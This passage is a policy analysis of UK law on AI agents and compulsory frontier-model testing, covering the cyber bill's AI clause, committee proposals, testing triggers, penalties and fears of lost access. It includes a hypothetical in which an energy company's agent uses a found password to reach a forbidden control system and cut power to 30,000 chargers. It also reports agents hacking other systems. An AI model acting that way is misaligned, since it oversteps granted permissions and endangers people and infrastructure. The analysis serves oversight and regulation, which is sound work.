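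However, the factsheet does not bind ministers, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The regulations will determine how wide the powers are, and a broad definition of "agent" or "loss of oversight" could cover many ordinary software faults.

The bill's power to designate critical suppliers is the most likely way to reach a developer. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), Narayan describes them as suppliers so pivotal that a compromise or outage in their systems could have "serious cascading impacts" on society and the economy. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives an example from the bill's explanatory notes, a laboratory that does pathology tests for the health service. A ransomware attack on the laboratory could disrupt hospitals even if their own computers were untouched.

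techUK sets out the tests that apply when the customer is an operator of an essential service. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to the operator, and must rely on network and information systems to do so. The regulator must also judge how much disruption an incident in those systems could cause, and consult before it designates anyone.

A developer could meet these tests if an electricity company used its model over the internet to run important equipment. The model would run on the developer's computers, so a fault there could stop the service. The case for designation would be much weaker if the company used the model only to draft letters to customers, because losing it for a day would not cut off anyone's power.

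Many companies will buy AI inside another firm's product, which makes the software firm, rather than the AI developer, their direct supplier. In September, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's amendment papers, that would have covered supply "through one or more intermediaries" if the essential service materially depended on it. Without such a change, half the electricity industry could depend on a developer that doesn't count as a direct supplier to any of it.

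It seems harder for the developer of an open-weight model to become a critical supplier, though Smith suggests that it could also happen. If an electricity company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may have no contract with the company and no part in running the service. The developer could close down without the electricity company noticing. Such a developer fits the critical supplier tests poorly, but ministers might still cover it in regulations made under the AI clause.

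### An agent escapes at an energy company

Tidewell, an imaginary British company, controls 400 megawatts of demand from electric car chargers. It pays drivers to let it decide when their cars charge, and uses an AI agent to make the schedule. The agent runs on a model from Larkfield, the imaginary Californian developer, which sells Tidewell access directly.

One evening the agent cannot meet its cost target with the permissions it has. It finds an engineer's password in a shared folder, logs in to a control system it was never meant to use, and switches off 30,000 chargers. Each was drawing 7 kilowatts, so demand on the grid falls by 210 megawatts within seconds. Tidewell's engineers notice, lock the account and restore the chargers 40 minutes later.

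Tidewell has to report this because it provides the service. At 400 megawatts, it is above the 300-megawatt threshold that DAC Beachcroft gives for large load controllers, so it answers jointly to the energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator. Under the bill as introduced, it would have to give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Larkfield does not have to report merely because its model was involved.

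The regulators can then investigate Tidewell using the bill's general powers, since the *Explanatory Notes* (2025) list separate clauses on requiring information, financial penalties and enforcement. They can ask why the password was in a shared folder and why one account could switch off so many chargers at once. Tidewell can give them the agent's logs. But because it did not build the model, it cannot explain why the model used the password or say whether it would do the same at another company.

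The AI clause could help answer those questions. An agent used a login without permission, which is a compromise that may be due to loss of control. If ministers have made the necessary regulations, an inspector could examine the agent as Tidewell had set it up, and Tidewell might have to pay for tests that replay the evening's events in an isolated copy of its network. The regulations will have to specify who inspects. The energy regulators know the grid, but few of their staff will have studied why a model acts outside its limits.

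Larkfield's obligations depend on decisions made before the incident. If the regulators have already designated it as a critical supplier, it has duties under the regime, and they can demand information from it. If they have not, they would have to rely on any provisions on developers in the regulations under the AI clause. If those regulations cover only the operators of essential services, Larkfield owes Tidewell what their contract requires, and its help to the regulators is voluntary.

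Even a cooperative Larkfield may have trouble helping if it has since replaced the model. The new version might leave the password alone even if the old one, which other companies still use, would not. Regulations that allowed testing would therefore need to require the developer to keep the version involved and its own records of the agent's requests.

A quieter incident could escape all of this. Suppose the agent had logged in with the engineer's password, looked around and switched nothing off. Tidewell might not notice for months, and a reporting deadline would not help until it did. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made this point in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). She said that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose, and that compulsory reporting would need to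 come with monitoring of agents as they run.

### The institute's part

Narayan said the institute was helping the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture department plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It was also one of the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Neither role gives it a right to obtain a model.

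Ministers could call on the institute's testers under the regulations, and would have good reason to in the Tidewell case. The institute has spent three years learning how AI agents behave when given tools and a hard problem, and an energy regulator would struggle to recruit the same people. But the institute is not a separate legal entity, so any formal power would probably belong to a minister or a regulator, with the institute's staff doing the work on their behalf.

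The findings might also reach the US government. Telecompaper reports that ministers proposed to restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. The US government could therefore learn of a fault in an American developer's system through a British inspection. Since the US government wanted to see new models first that autumn, this might make it more comfortable with the inspections, though it might not reassure the developer.

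These powers do not require companies to submit models before release. If Larkfield launches a new model next month, the clause does not require it to tell the institute, wait for tests or provide a version without safeguards. Larkfield can release the model with a serious flaw that nobody outside the company has looked for. The powers could apply only once the model was in use in an essential service and something there had gone wrong, by which time the harm may already be done.

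The clause also would probably not have applied to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own test environment. It is better suited to a danger that will grow as essential services hand more of their work to agents. Inspections after an incident are useful against that danger, much as air accident investigators make later flights safer without having approved the aircraft.

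### A week's notice

The government tabled the clause on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it seven days later. The bill had been in Parliament since November 2025. MPs had finished with it on 16 June, and the Lords committee stage had ended on 3 September. So neither House considered the clause at committee stage, which is meant for detailed work.

Smith complained that the government had acted "quietly" and that 26 October was probably the only real chance to examine the clause. The first complaint is a little unfair, since Narayan had announced the plan in a speech and a statement to both Houses. But he had also promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, and a week is a short time for that. After 26 October, MPs would still get to debate the clause when the bill returned to the Commons, though they usually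 have only a few hours for all the Lords' changes together.

The shortage of time matters more because the clause leaves so much to ministers. A Lords committee that checks how much law-making power bills give to ministers reported on this bill on 21 July, three months before the clause existed, and already had objections. Clement-Jones followed one of its recommendations by trying to remove a power for ministers to amend the Act itself through regulations, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments.

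Ministers reasonably want flexibility, because a definition of an AI agent written into an Act in 2026 could be out of date by 2028, and changing it would take another Act. Consultation will also give companies and experts more time with the regulations than peers had with the clause. But Parliament will not be able to amend the regulations and rarely rejects any, so MPs who think that the definition is too wide, or that developers are treated too leniently, will have little chance to change them.

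After the vote on 26 October, the bill still needed a third reading in the Lords, and the Commons had to agree to the Lords' changes. There is no known record of royal assent by early December. Even if assent comes soon, the consultation and the regulations have to follow, so the first inspection under the clause is unlikely before well into 2027.

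## November 2026: the proposals for a legal duty, part by part

The clause on AI agents gave nobody a right to examine a model before its release. On 18 November 2026, about three weeks after the Lords agreed to the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which recommended ways to fill that gap and nine others.

The committee has eleven members from three parties. On 13 October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then put their evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The institute and senior officials appeared last.

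### What the committee wanted

Five of the committee's ten gaps bear directly on a duty to cooperate. A power of model access would let testers examine the model. Under independent verification, an outside party would check the developer's safety claims, perhaps using its records as well as tests. A requirement for evidence before release would oblige the developer to make the case that its model was safe enough to launch. Incident reporting would cover what goes wrong at any stage, and a power to stop would let someone restrict or halt a deployment.

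Parliament could enact any one of these proposals without the others, but some would work badly alone. Evidence that a company provides before release is only its word unless somebody verifies it. Access depends partly on protection for whistleblowers, because the institute cannot demand access to a model it does not know exists, and the developer's staff are the people most likely to tell it.

The committee also thought that Britain might need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Unlike a duty to cooperate, this would make a developer answerable for the consequences of releasing a model with a known flaw. Test results would help enforce the duty by showing what the developer knew. But that would also give companies a reason to avoid testing, which is an argument for making the tests compulsory.

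The MPs also wanted to protect and strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies. They wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks are acceptable, but in their summary they did not say which body should hold the new powers.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up part of this agenda. He told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He presented these ideas as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and did not announce a bill.

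### The other proposals

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent group that researches data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator. The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

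The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, had proposed something narrower in September 2025. Under its plan, ministers would have emergency powers in a crisis to demand information from AI companies, give them orders and limit the use of a model if necessary. Whittaker explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the centre modelled the plan on Britain's approach to biological security and also wanted companies to report serious incidents.

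The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the only one of these proposals written as a full legal text. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Its main purpose is to ban superintelligent AI, but its inspection powers would suit a much milder law.

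| Proposal | Who would hold the powers | Access to models | Power over release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, September 2025 | The government | Information from companies in an emergency | Directions to companies and limits on access in a crisis |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2026 | A dedicated regulator | Compulsory, for testing | Conditions on release, and intervention against harm |
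| ControlAI, September 2026 | The Home Secretary, who could delegate enforcement | Inspectors could demand access to any AI system | Suspension notices and emergency directions |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Left open in its summary | Statutory power | Power to restrict or halt deployment |

The emergency powers the think tank proposes would not help testers examine an ordinary model before launch, because there would be no emergency yet. The regulator the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes could act before launch, but it would need permanent staff and a standard for release.

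### Who should hold the powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that, under the present system, AISI has world-class technical skill but is disconnected from regulatory action, so it can identify a risk that nobody then prevents. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, also wants a regulator, but worries that companies would tell AISI less if the regulator could use what they said against them. He would therefore keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they share. He adds that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to Ofcom or the Competition and Markets Authority.

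These two aims conflict. If the regulator cannot see AISI's results, it has to repeat the tests, probably with staff hired from AISI. If the regulator can see everything, a developer that voluntarily gives AISI an early prototype is in effect giving it to the regulator too.

Parliament could avoid this problem by treating compulsory and voluntary information differently. The regulator would receive the results of any test the law required. AISI would not pass on anything else a developer volunteered, such as details of an experimental safeguard, unless it revealed a serious and immediate danger. That exception is hard to define, but without it AISI might have to keep quiet about a model that was attacking hospitals.

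AISI could hold an access power without becoming a regulator. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to produce evidence and publishes its findings, but it does not ground aircraft or punish airlines. The Civil Aviation Authority decides who may fly. AISI could have a similar role, but because it is part of a government department, it would need its own legal identity or a minister to hold the power for it.

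Existing regulators are a poor alternative. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office cannot approve or refuse new AI products in advance, because their powers apply when someone deploys a product for a particular use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their models. Adding another regulator with a narrow remit would not fix either problem.

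The Home Secretary, ControlAI's choice, could act quickly and see secret intelligence. But foreign governments and investors lobby ministers, and a decision to hold back an American company's model would be hard to separate from any trade talks under way at the time. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in October, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow, and giving it the power to block releases would make its position much more difficult. The strongest arrangement is probably for AISI to test models and a separate regulator to decide whether to block them, even though the regulator would cost money and take time to set up.

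### Powers already in law

The closest existing precedent is the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access.

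This would not give a British tester the pre-launch access that AISI wants most. The Commission needs a reason to evaluate a particular model, and developers have no general duty to submit every model for government testing before launch. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

That exclusion became important soon after the Commission could start using its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such tests outside the Commission's powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The first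 serious use of the powers may therefore depend on whether they cover the period before release. A British Act could specify in one sentence whether its own powers cover that period.

Britain already gives regulators in other fields strong powers to demand information. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require an online service to hand over information, or to test its systems while Ofcom watches remotely. It can also get a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company pays. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long had a similar power over banks and other financial firms under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

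Skilled-person reports let a regulator examine a specialised problem without employing every kind of specialist. The hope of more work from the company may bias the expert, so the regulator appoints the expert or approves the company's choice. For a frontier model, AISI could do the work itself or approve a private evaluator such as METR.

The FCA's Principle 11 also comes very close to a general duty to cooperate. It requires firms to deal with regulators openly and cooperatively, and to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. A firm therefore cannot excuse its silence by saying that nobody asked the right question. A similar rule for AI developers might have revealed the message board at OpenAI in May 2026, provided that the staff who had seen it told the people responsible for disclosure.

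### Which developers the duty would cover

The simplest threshold is the amount of computation used in training. For many models, a rough estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 at which California's 2025 frontier AI law starts to apply.

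A developer can calculate this figure before training finishes, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But the figure measures the resources used in training, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer. Any number in an Act would go out of date, so ministers would need the power to change it.

A threshold based on capability is closer to the danger. The law might cover any model that can take over one of AISI's cyber ranges. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the law lets them test it, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could avoid the test. ControlAI's bill has a deeper form of this problem. It defines superintelligence by a system's ability to neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and a court would struggle to apply that definition to a system nobody had yet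 built.

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares universities and small firms. California uses one for its heaviest duties, which apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that had not started selling anything, or a company that gave its best model away.

A workable law would probably base the duty to notify the government on computation, and let the regulator designate other developers on evidence from their existing models. If AISI found that a small company's open-weight model could take over a well-defended network, it would be too late to test that model before release, but the law would cover the company's next one.

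### What would trigger it

A duty that began at the start of training would give the government the most warning, but testers would have little to examine. Notice at that stage would be useful mainly because the government would know a model was coming. The EU has a similar rule, under which a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold or learning that it will.

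If the duty began when a company first used a model internally, it would cover the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, as well as unreleased models that companies use to build their next ones. But developers try out new versions constantly. If each needed a full government test, AISI would have more tests than it could handle and would learn little from most of them. A more manageable rule would require companies to notify AISI at that stage and give it the right to follow up on any model that looked unusual.

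Release is the obvious trigger for a full test, but it needs a careful definition. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while opening it to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. An Act could define release as giving a model to anyone outside the company other than its contractors and testers. That definition would cover both cases, although it would be harder to enforce against a launch limited to American organisations.

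Updates are the hardest case. A developer might delay a security fix if every change required a new test, but if no change did, it could submit a weak version and improve it the day after launch. EU guidance treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A British rule with the same threshold would miss a small amount of extra training that removed a safeguard. It would be better to require a new test when the model's scores on the developer's own dangerous-capability tests rise materially, or when there is any weakening of the safeguards that AISI tested.

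Incidents need a separate trigger because they can happen at any time, not just around a launch. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms. Short deadlines produce less detailed reports, but a warning that arrives after 15 days is little help to the agent's next target. ControlAI's proposal would also reduce the legal risk for people who report their own incidents, by requiring ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme for those who had taken proper precautions.

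### What the developer would hand over

A law could list the access a company must give, such as the version of the model that customers will get, a version without safeguards, and the records of the company's own tests. Both sides would know what to expect, but the list would reflect the testing methods in use when Parliament passed it. AISI now has reason to want to fine-tune models and examine their internal activity, which the negotiators at Bletchley in 2023 were not generally asking for.

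The alternative is a general duty to provide whatever testers reasonably need, as ControlAI proposes. Under its proposal, inspectors could demand access to any AI system, including its interfaces and tools, operate and test it themselves, and require the technical help needed for an effective evaluation. The word "reasonably" leaves room for disputes, which a developer under commercial pressure could prolong until the testing period ends. An Act could combine a general duty with a code that the regulator updates each year, and let the regulator settle disputes within days.

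Few tests require a copy of the model's weights. Requiring companies to hand over a copy for every model would give spies a second place to steal the weights from, so testers should normally have to show that remote access is not enough before getting a copy.

The most likely failure is poor cooperation rather than refusal. A company might provide a version with the wrong settings, answer questions slowly, or send documents without anyone who can explain them. It might do so by accident, as may have happened with GPT-5.5. The law can ensure companies gain less from this by starting the testing period only when the model works.

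### How long the testers would have

A fixed minimum period is easy for companies to plan around. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Four weeks would allow a second round of attempts and some time to test any repairs, though biology studies with human volunteers could still take longer.

Letting testing last until the testers were satisfied would avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but a slow or cautious public body could then delay a product indefinitely. Britain's system for screening company takeovers on national security grounds is a possible compromise. Officials have 30 working days for a first review, counted from when they accept the notification as complete, and can extend the period if they decide to look more closely. A similar rule for AI models would give most launches a predictable date and reserve longer tests for models that raised concerns.

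The deadline should bind AISI too. If it has too few staff to test three models that arrive in the same week, the developers should not have to delay their launches. This rule is uncomfortable for safety campaigners because a model could be released partly tested, but without it ministers could turn a testing law into a ban by underfunding the testers.

### Secrets and publication

Developers would be handing over highly valuable commercial information. The Financial Services and Markets Act makes it a criminal offence for officials to disclose a firm's confidential information without a lawful reason, and an AI law could do the same. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. ControlAI's bill would let inspectors order a company not to watch or record an evaluation, except as needed to give technical help.

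But the same bill's confidentiality rules go too far. Officials could use the information they obtain only to carry out functions under the Act, whose purpose would be to prevent superintelligence, or to prosecute offences under it. An inspector who found that a model could break into common hospital software might therefore not have the authority to warn the hospitals. A testing law should expressly allow officials to warn potential victims and the National Cyber Security Centre.

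The agreements that private evaluators reached with AI companies in autumn 2026 are a useful guide to what can be published. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies thus accepted that outsiders could criticise them in public, which weakens any claim that companies could not tolerate a law with similar terms.

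Redactions can still hide important evidence. On 30 November Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence" published by an evaluator about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne). He did not name the evaluator. Reviewers can partly remedy this by explaining how the missing evidence affected their conclusions, as METR did in its October review of an Anthropic risk report. METR was able to tell readers that examples missing from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

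An Act could give AISI that right and also require it to publish a summary of its results and the dates on which it received each model. The regulator, rather than the company, would decide any dispute about redactions. Publication might have to wait until the developer had fixed any flaw that criminals could exploit. That delay would need a limit, or a company could keep a report secret by never fixing the flaw.

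### What would follow a bad result

The mildest option is to require a developer to respond in writing when AISI finds a serious flaw. The developer would have to say what it would do about the flaw, or why it would launch anyway, and AISI would publish the response once that was safe. This would suit AISI, which does not declare models safe or unsafe. But the requirement relies on embarrassment, which works less well on a company whose rival has just launched.

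Emergency powers would go further, but only in rare cases. Under ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if certain dangerous capabilities in its model posed a material risk to national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. To renew the order, the minister would have to review it and give Parliament reasons. Sobel's earlier amendment on shutting down data centres applied only where there was a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Closing a data centre could cut off hospitals and businesses that also used it, and would not stop copies of the model from running abroad.

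The regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute could set conditions in advance, so developers would know what they had to achieve. In 2025 the institute asked ministers who would decide what "safe AI" means and how the government could know that a system was safe to deploy, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). It compared AI with aviation and medicines, where regulators do give such approvals. Those regulators have decades of accident records and clinical trials, and nobody has comparable evidence about frontier models. A regulator could feasibly set a narrow standard, such as how many hours a skilled tester needs to get past the safeguards on biological weapons, but it could not yet certify that a model is safe in general.

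Open-weight models justify a stricter rule because a regulator cannot order them recalled once they are released. The committee listed irreversible release as a separate gap. A regulator might reasonably insist on finishing its tests before the weights are released, even if it would let a similar closed model launch on schedule.

### The penalty

To deter a company, a fine has to exceed what the company would lose by complying. Suppose Larkfield expects a new model to bring in £20 million a week. Delaying the launch by four weeks for testing would cost it about £80 million, so if the maximum fine were fixed at £17 million, Larkfield would save money by skipping the tests. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be even less of a deterrent on its own.

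At the EU's rate of 3% of worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be £240 million, three times the cost of the delay. At the Online Safety Act's rate of 10%, it would be £800 million, more than two and a half years of Larkfield's British sales. A company facing that might decide that Britain was not worth the risk. The right figure is therefore somewhere in between, and a daily fine that stops when the company complies may work better than the threat of a single enormous one.

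Personal liability is harder to write off as a business expense. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering its information request, and that manager can commit an offence if the company fails to comply. ControlAI proposes up to two years in prison for obstructing an inspector, and up to life for building superintelligence. These threats would matter most to executives who live in Britain. The bill covers only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, including those directed from abroad, so it would affect Google DeepMind's staff in London far more than Larkfield's in California.

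Careless drafting can also leave a duty without a penalty. Clause 20 of ControlAI's bill sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but that clause is about how often ministers must review an assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9), so a developer that ignored the required precautions would have a good argument that no fine applied.

### One release under a drafted duty

Suppose Parliament passes an Act with these terms, in force from the start of 2028:

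- A developer must notify AISI within 14 days of first using a model internally, if training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It must give AISI two working versions, one with safeguards and one without, at least 28 days before release in Britain.
- AISI must report a serious flaw to the developer and the regulator at once, and has the last seven days to test any repair.
- If testers can get past the safeguards in under 40 hours of work, the regulator may delay the release by 28 days, and may renew the delay once.
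- AISI publishes a summary 14 days after release.

Larkfield has a new model that it wants to launch on 20 March.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Larkfield's engineers start using the model to write code |
| 24 January | Deadline for notifying AISI |
| 21 February | Larkfield provides both versions, but the one without safeguards does not work |
| 25 February | Larkfield fixes the fault and the 28 days begin, so the earliest launch is now 24 March |
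| 10 March | Testers get past the safeguards after 11 hours; Larkfield says a full repair will take ten weeks |
| 17 March | Larkfield offers a temporary filter, which testers beat in nine hours |
| 24 March | The regulator delays the release until 21 April |
| 21 April | The regulator renews the delay until 19 May |
| 19 May | Larkfield finishes the repair and the delay expires |

The early stages go well. The four days lost to a faulty version delay Larkfield's launch instead of shortening the testers' time. After the flaw is discovered, the government has two weeks to warn likely targets before the earliest possible launch. If the Act had created only a duty to cooperate, Larkfield could have launched on 24 March with the weak filter, but it would have known that AISI would publish its findings on 7 April.

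In the last stage, the repair is ready on the day the regulator's power runs out, so Larkfield can launch before anyone outside the company has checked it. Parliament could prevent this by letting a delay end only after the testers have had a week with the repaired version, with an overall limit on the delay.

The regulator also controls only the British launch. If Larkfield released the model in the United States on 20 March as planned, a criminal there could use it against a hospital in Leeds the same evening. The British tests would still help, because AISI would have found the flaw ten days earlier and could have told the hospital what to expect.

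## December 2026: whether a legal duty would cost Britain its access

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing of frontier models a legal duty. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the models if it passed such a law. In June Baroness Lloyd had given peers a different reason for not legislating, which was that existing regulators could deal with AI at the point of use. Reynolds's reason is harder to answer because it applies even to a narrow law covering only a handful of developers.

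### What Reynolds said, and the replies

*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds thought compulsory testing would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. He said the problem would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He added that much of the AI race was between the United States and China, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), a Press Association report, says Reynolds thought it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

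Officials had the narrower worry that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Liam Byrne, whose committee wrote *Guardrails for growth*, took the opposite view from Reynolds, arguing that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The day before Reynolds's interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, asked developers in America and China to let independent testers examine their models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she told the Doha Forum in Qatar (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wanted such testing to become as established as safety assessment in aviation and medicines, and to cover open-weight models too, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*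 (2026).

Her point about recall is strictly true only of open-weight models. Anthropic switched off two closed models for every customer in June, though withdrawing a model does not undo harm it has already done. A minister could also share her aim of making testing normal and still oppose a legal duty, because testing could become normal through habit. But companies would find that habit hard to keep up when a rival is about to launch.

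The government had not formally ruled out a law when Reynolds argued against one. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the institute, had told Byrne in September that he was ruling nothing out. Business Quarter reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international rules but has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the negotiations finish.

### The argument from lost access

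Reynolds's argument has four premises:

1. Britain needs the newest models, partly to defend itself against attackers who use them.
2. Foreign companies control these models and can choose not to offer them in Britain.
3. A legal duty to submit models for testing would make some of these companies stay away or launch late.
4. Losing the models would do more harm than testing them would prevent.

Britain needs the models. Smith gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Defenders without such tools would have to hope that others found the flaws before criminals did. Britain also depends on foreign companies for the models. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model of its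 own.

The meaning of "access" is less clear. Reynolds seemed to worry mainly about British customers being able to buy models once they are on sale, while the officials seemed to worry mainly about the institute's early access. A law could harm one kind of access without affecting the other. Keeping access voluntary does not guarantee it, since both kinds suffered in 2026 without any British law. Washington cut off foreign users in June, and the institute went without Mythos 5.1 in September.

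Reynolds was answering people who want to slow AI down as well as those who only want it tested. A duty to cooperate need not delay a launch if the developer hands over the model early enough. His argument is strongest against a regulator that could block a launch, because a company might then lose weeks of sales no matter how promptly it cooperated.

Narayan told the same committee that a sovereign country needs access to critical inputs and the ability to "shape this in the light of your values". Reynolds would give up some of that ability in order to protect access. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely companies are to stay away, and for how long.

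### What the study of delayed releases can show

The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares the releases in the United States, the EU and Britain, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

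These percentages correspond to about 27 British and 41 European cases, for a study total of 68. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text-only models.

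The 7% figure is evidence, as Smith argues, that regulation is already delaying British access. But it is weak evidence about the effect of a testing law, because Britain had no such law during those eight years. A company can comply with a testing duty by handing over the model, but if the way it trained the model breaches data protection law, it cannot easily change that afterwards.

The EU's AI Act might have been a better comparison, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it had caused any delays. That is not very reassuring either, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended.

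The researchers also had to infer companies' motives from public sources. A company may prefer to blame a regulator for a late launch than admit that its product was not ready, which would inflate the regulatory share. But a company that expects trouble with regulators might never announce a launch date, and its reasons would be hard to find.

The comparison between Britain and the EU is more informative. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, yet the EU had more delays, probably because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) notes that the EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which companies often cite when they launch late there. That law may therefore explain some of the difference. But the comparison still suggests that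 a testing law would cause fewer delays if the government settled the definitions and deadlines before the duty began.

A percentage of releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a company's best one. Britain never had to wait for a model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance. The EU waited for one such model, Claude 3 Opus. Its web app arrived there 71 days late, although European developers could build products on the model from the same day as Americans. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, the highest rate of the four companies.

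Delays became rarer, and no publicly released models were delayed in the first five months of 2026. The researchers thought that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than regulation. One of them, John Lidiard, told Markeviciute that policymakers should treat delays as "a factor" in designing AI rules. That seems right, but it is a weaker conclusion than Reynolds's, because ministers could take delays into account and still decide to legislate.

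### Would a developer leave a market of Britain's size?

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) took the risk seriously. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to give up, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Britain's market is smaller, so a "London Effect" is less likely, and companies might leave if Britain demanded something they were not already doing. To reduce this risk, the paper proposed basing the British rules on existing practice and international commitments.

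Suppose Larkfield sells £300 million of AI a year in Britain, about £5.8 million a week, and British testing will finish four weeks after the company's preferred launch date.

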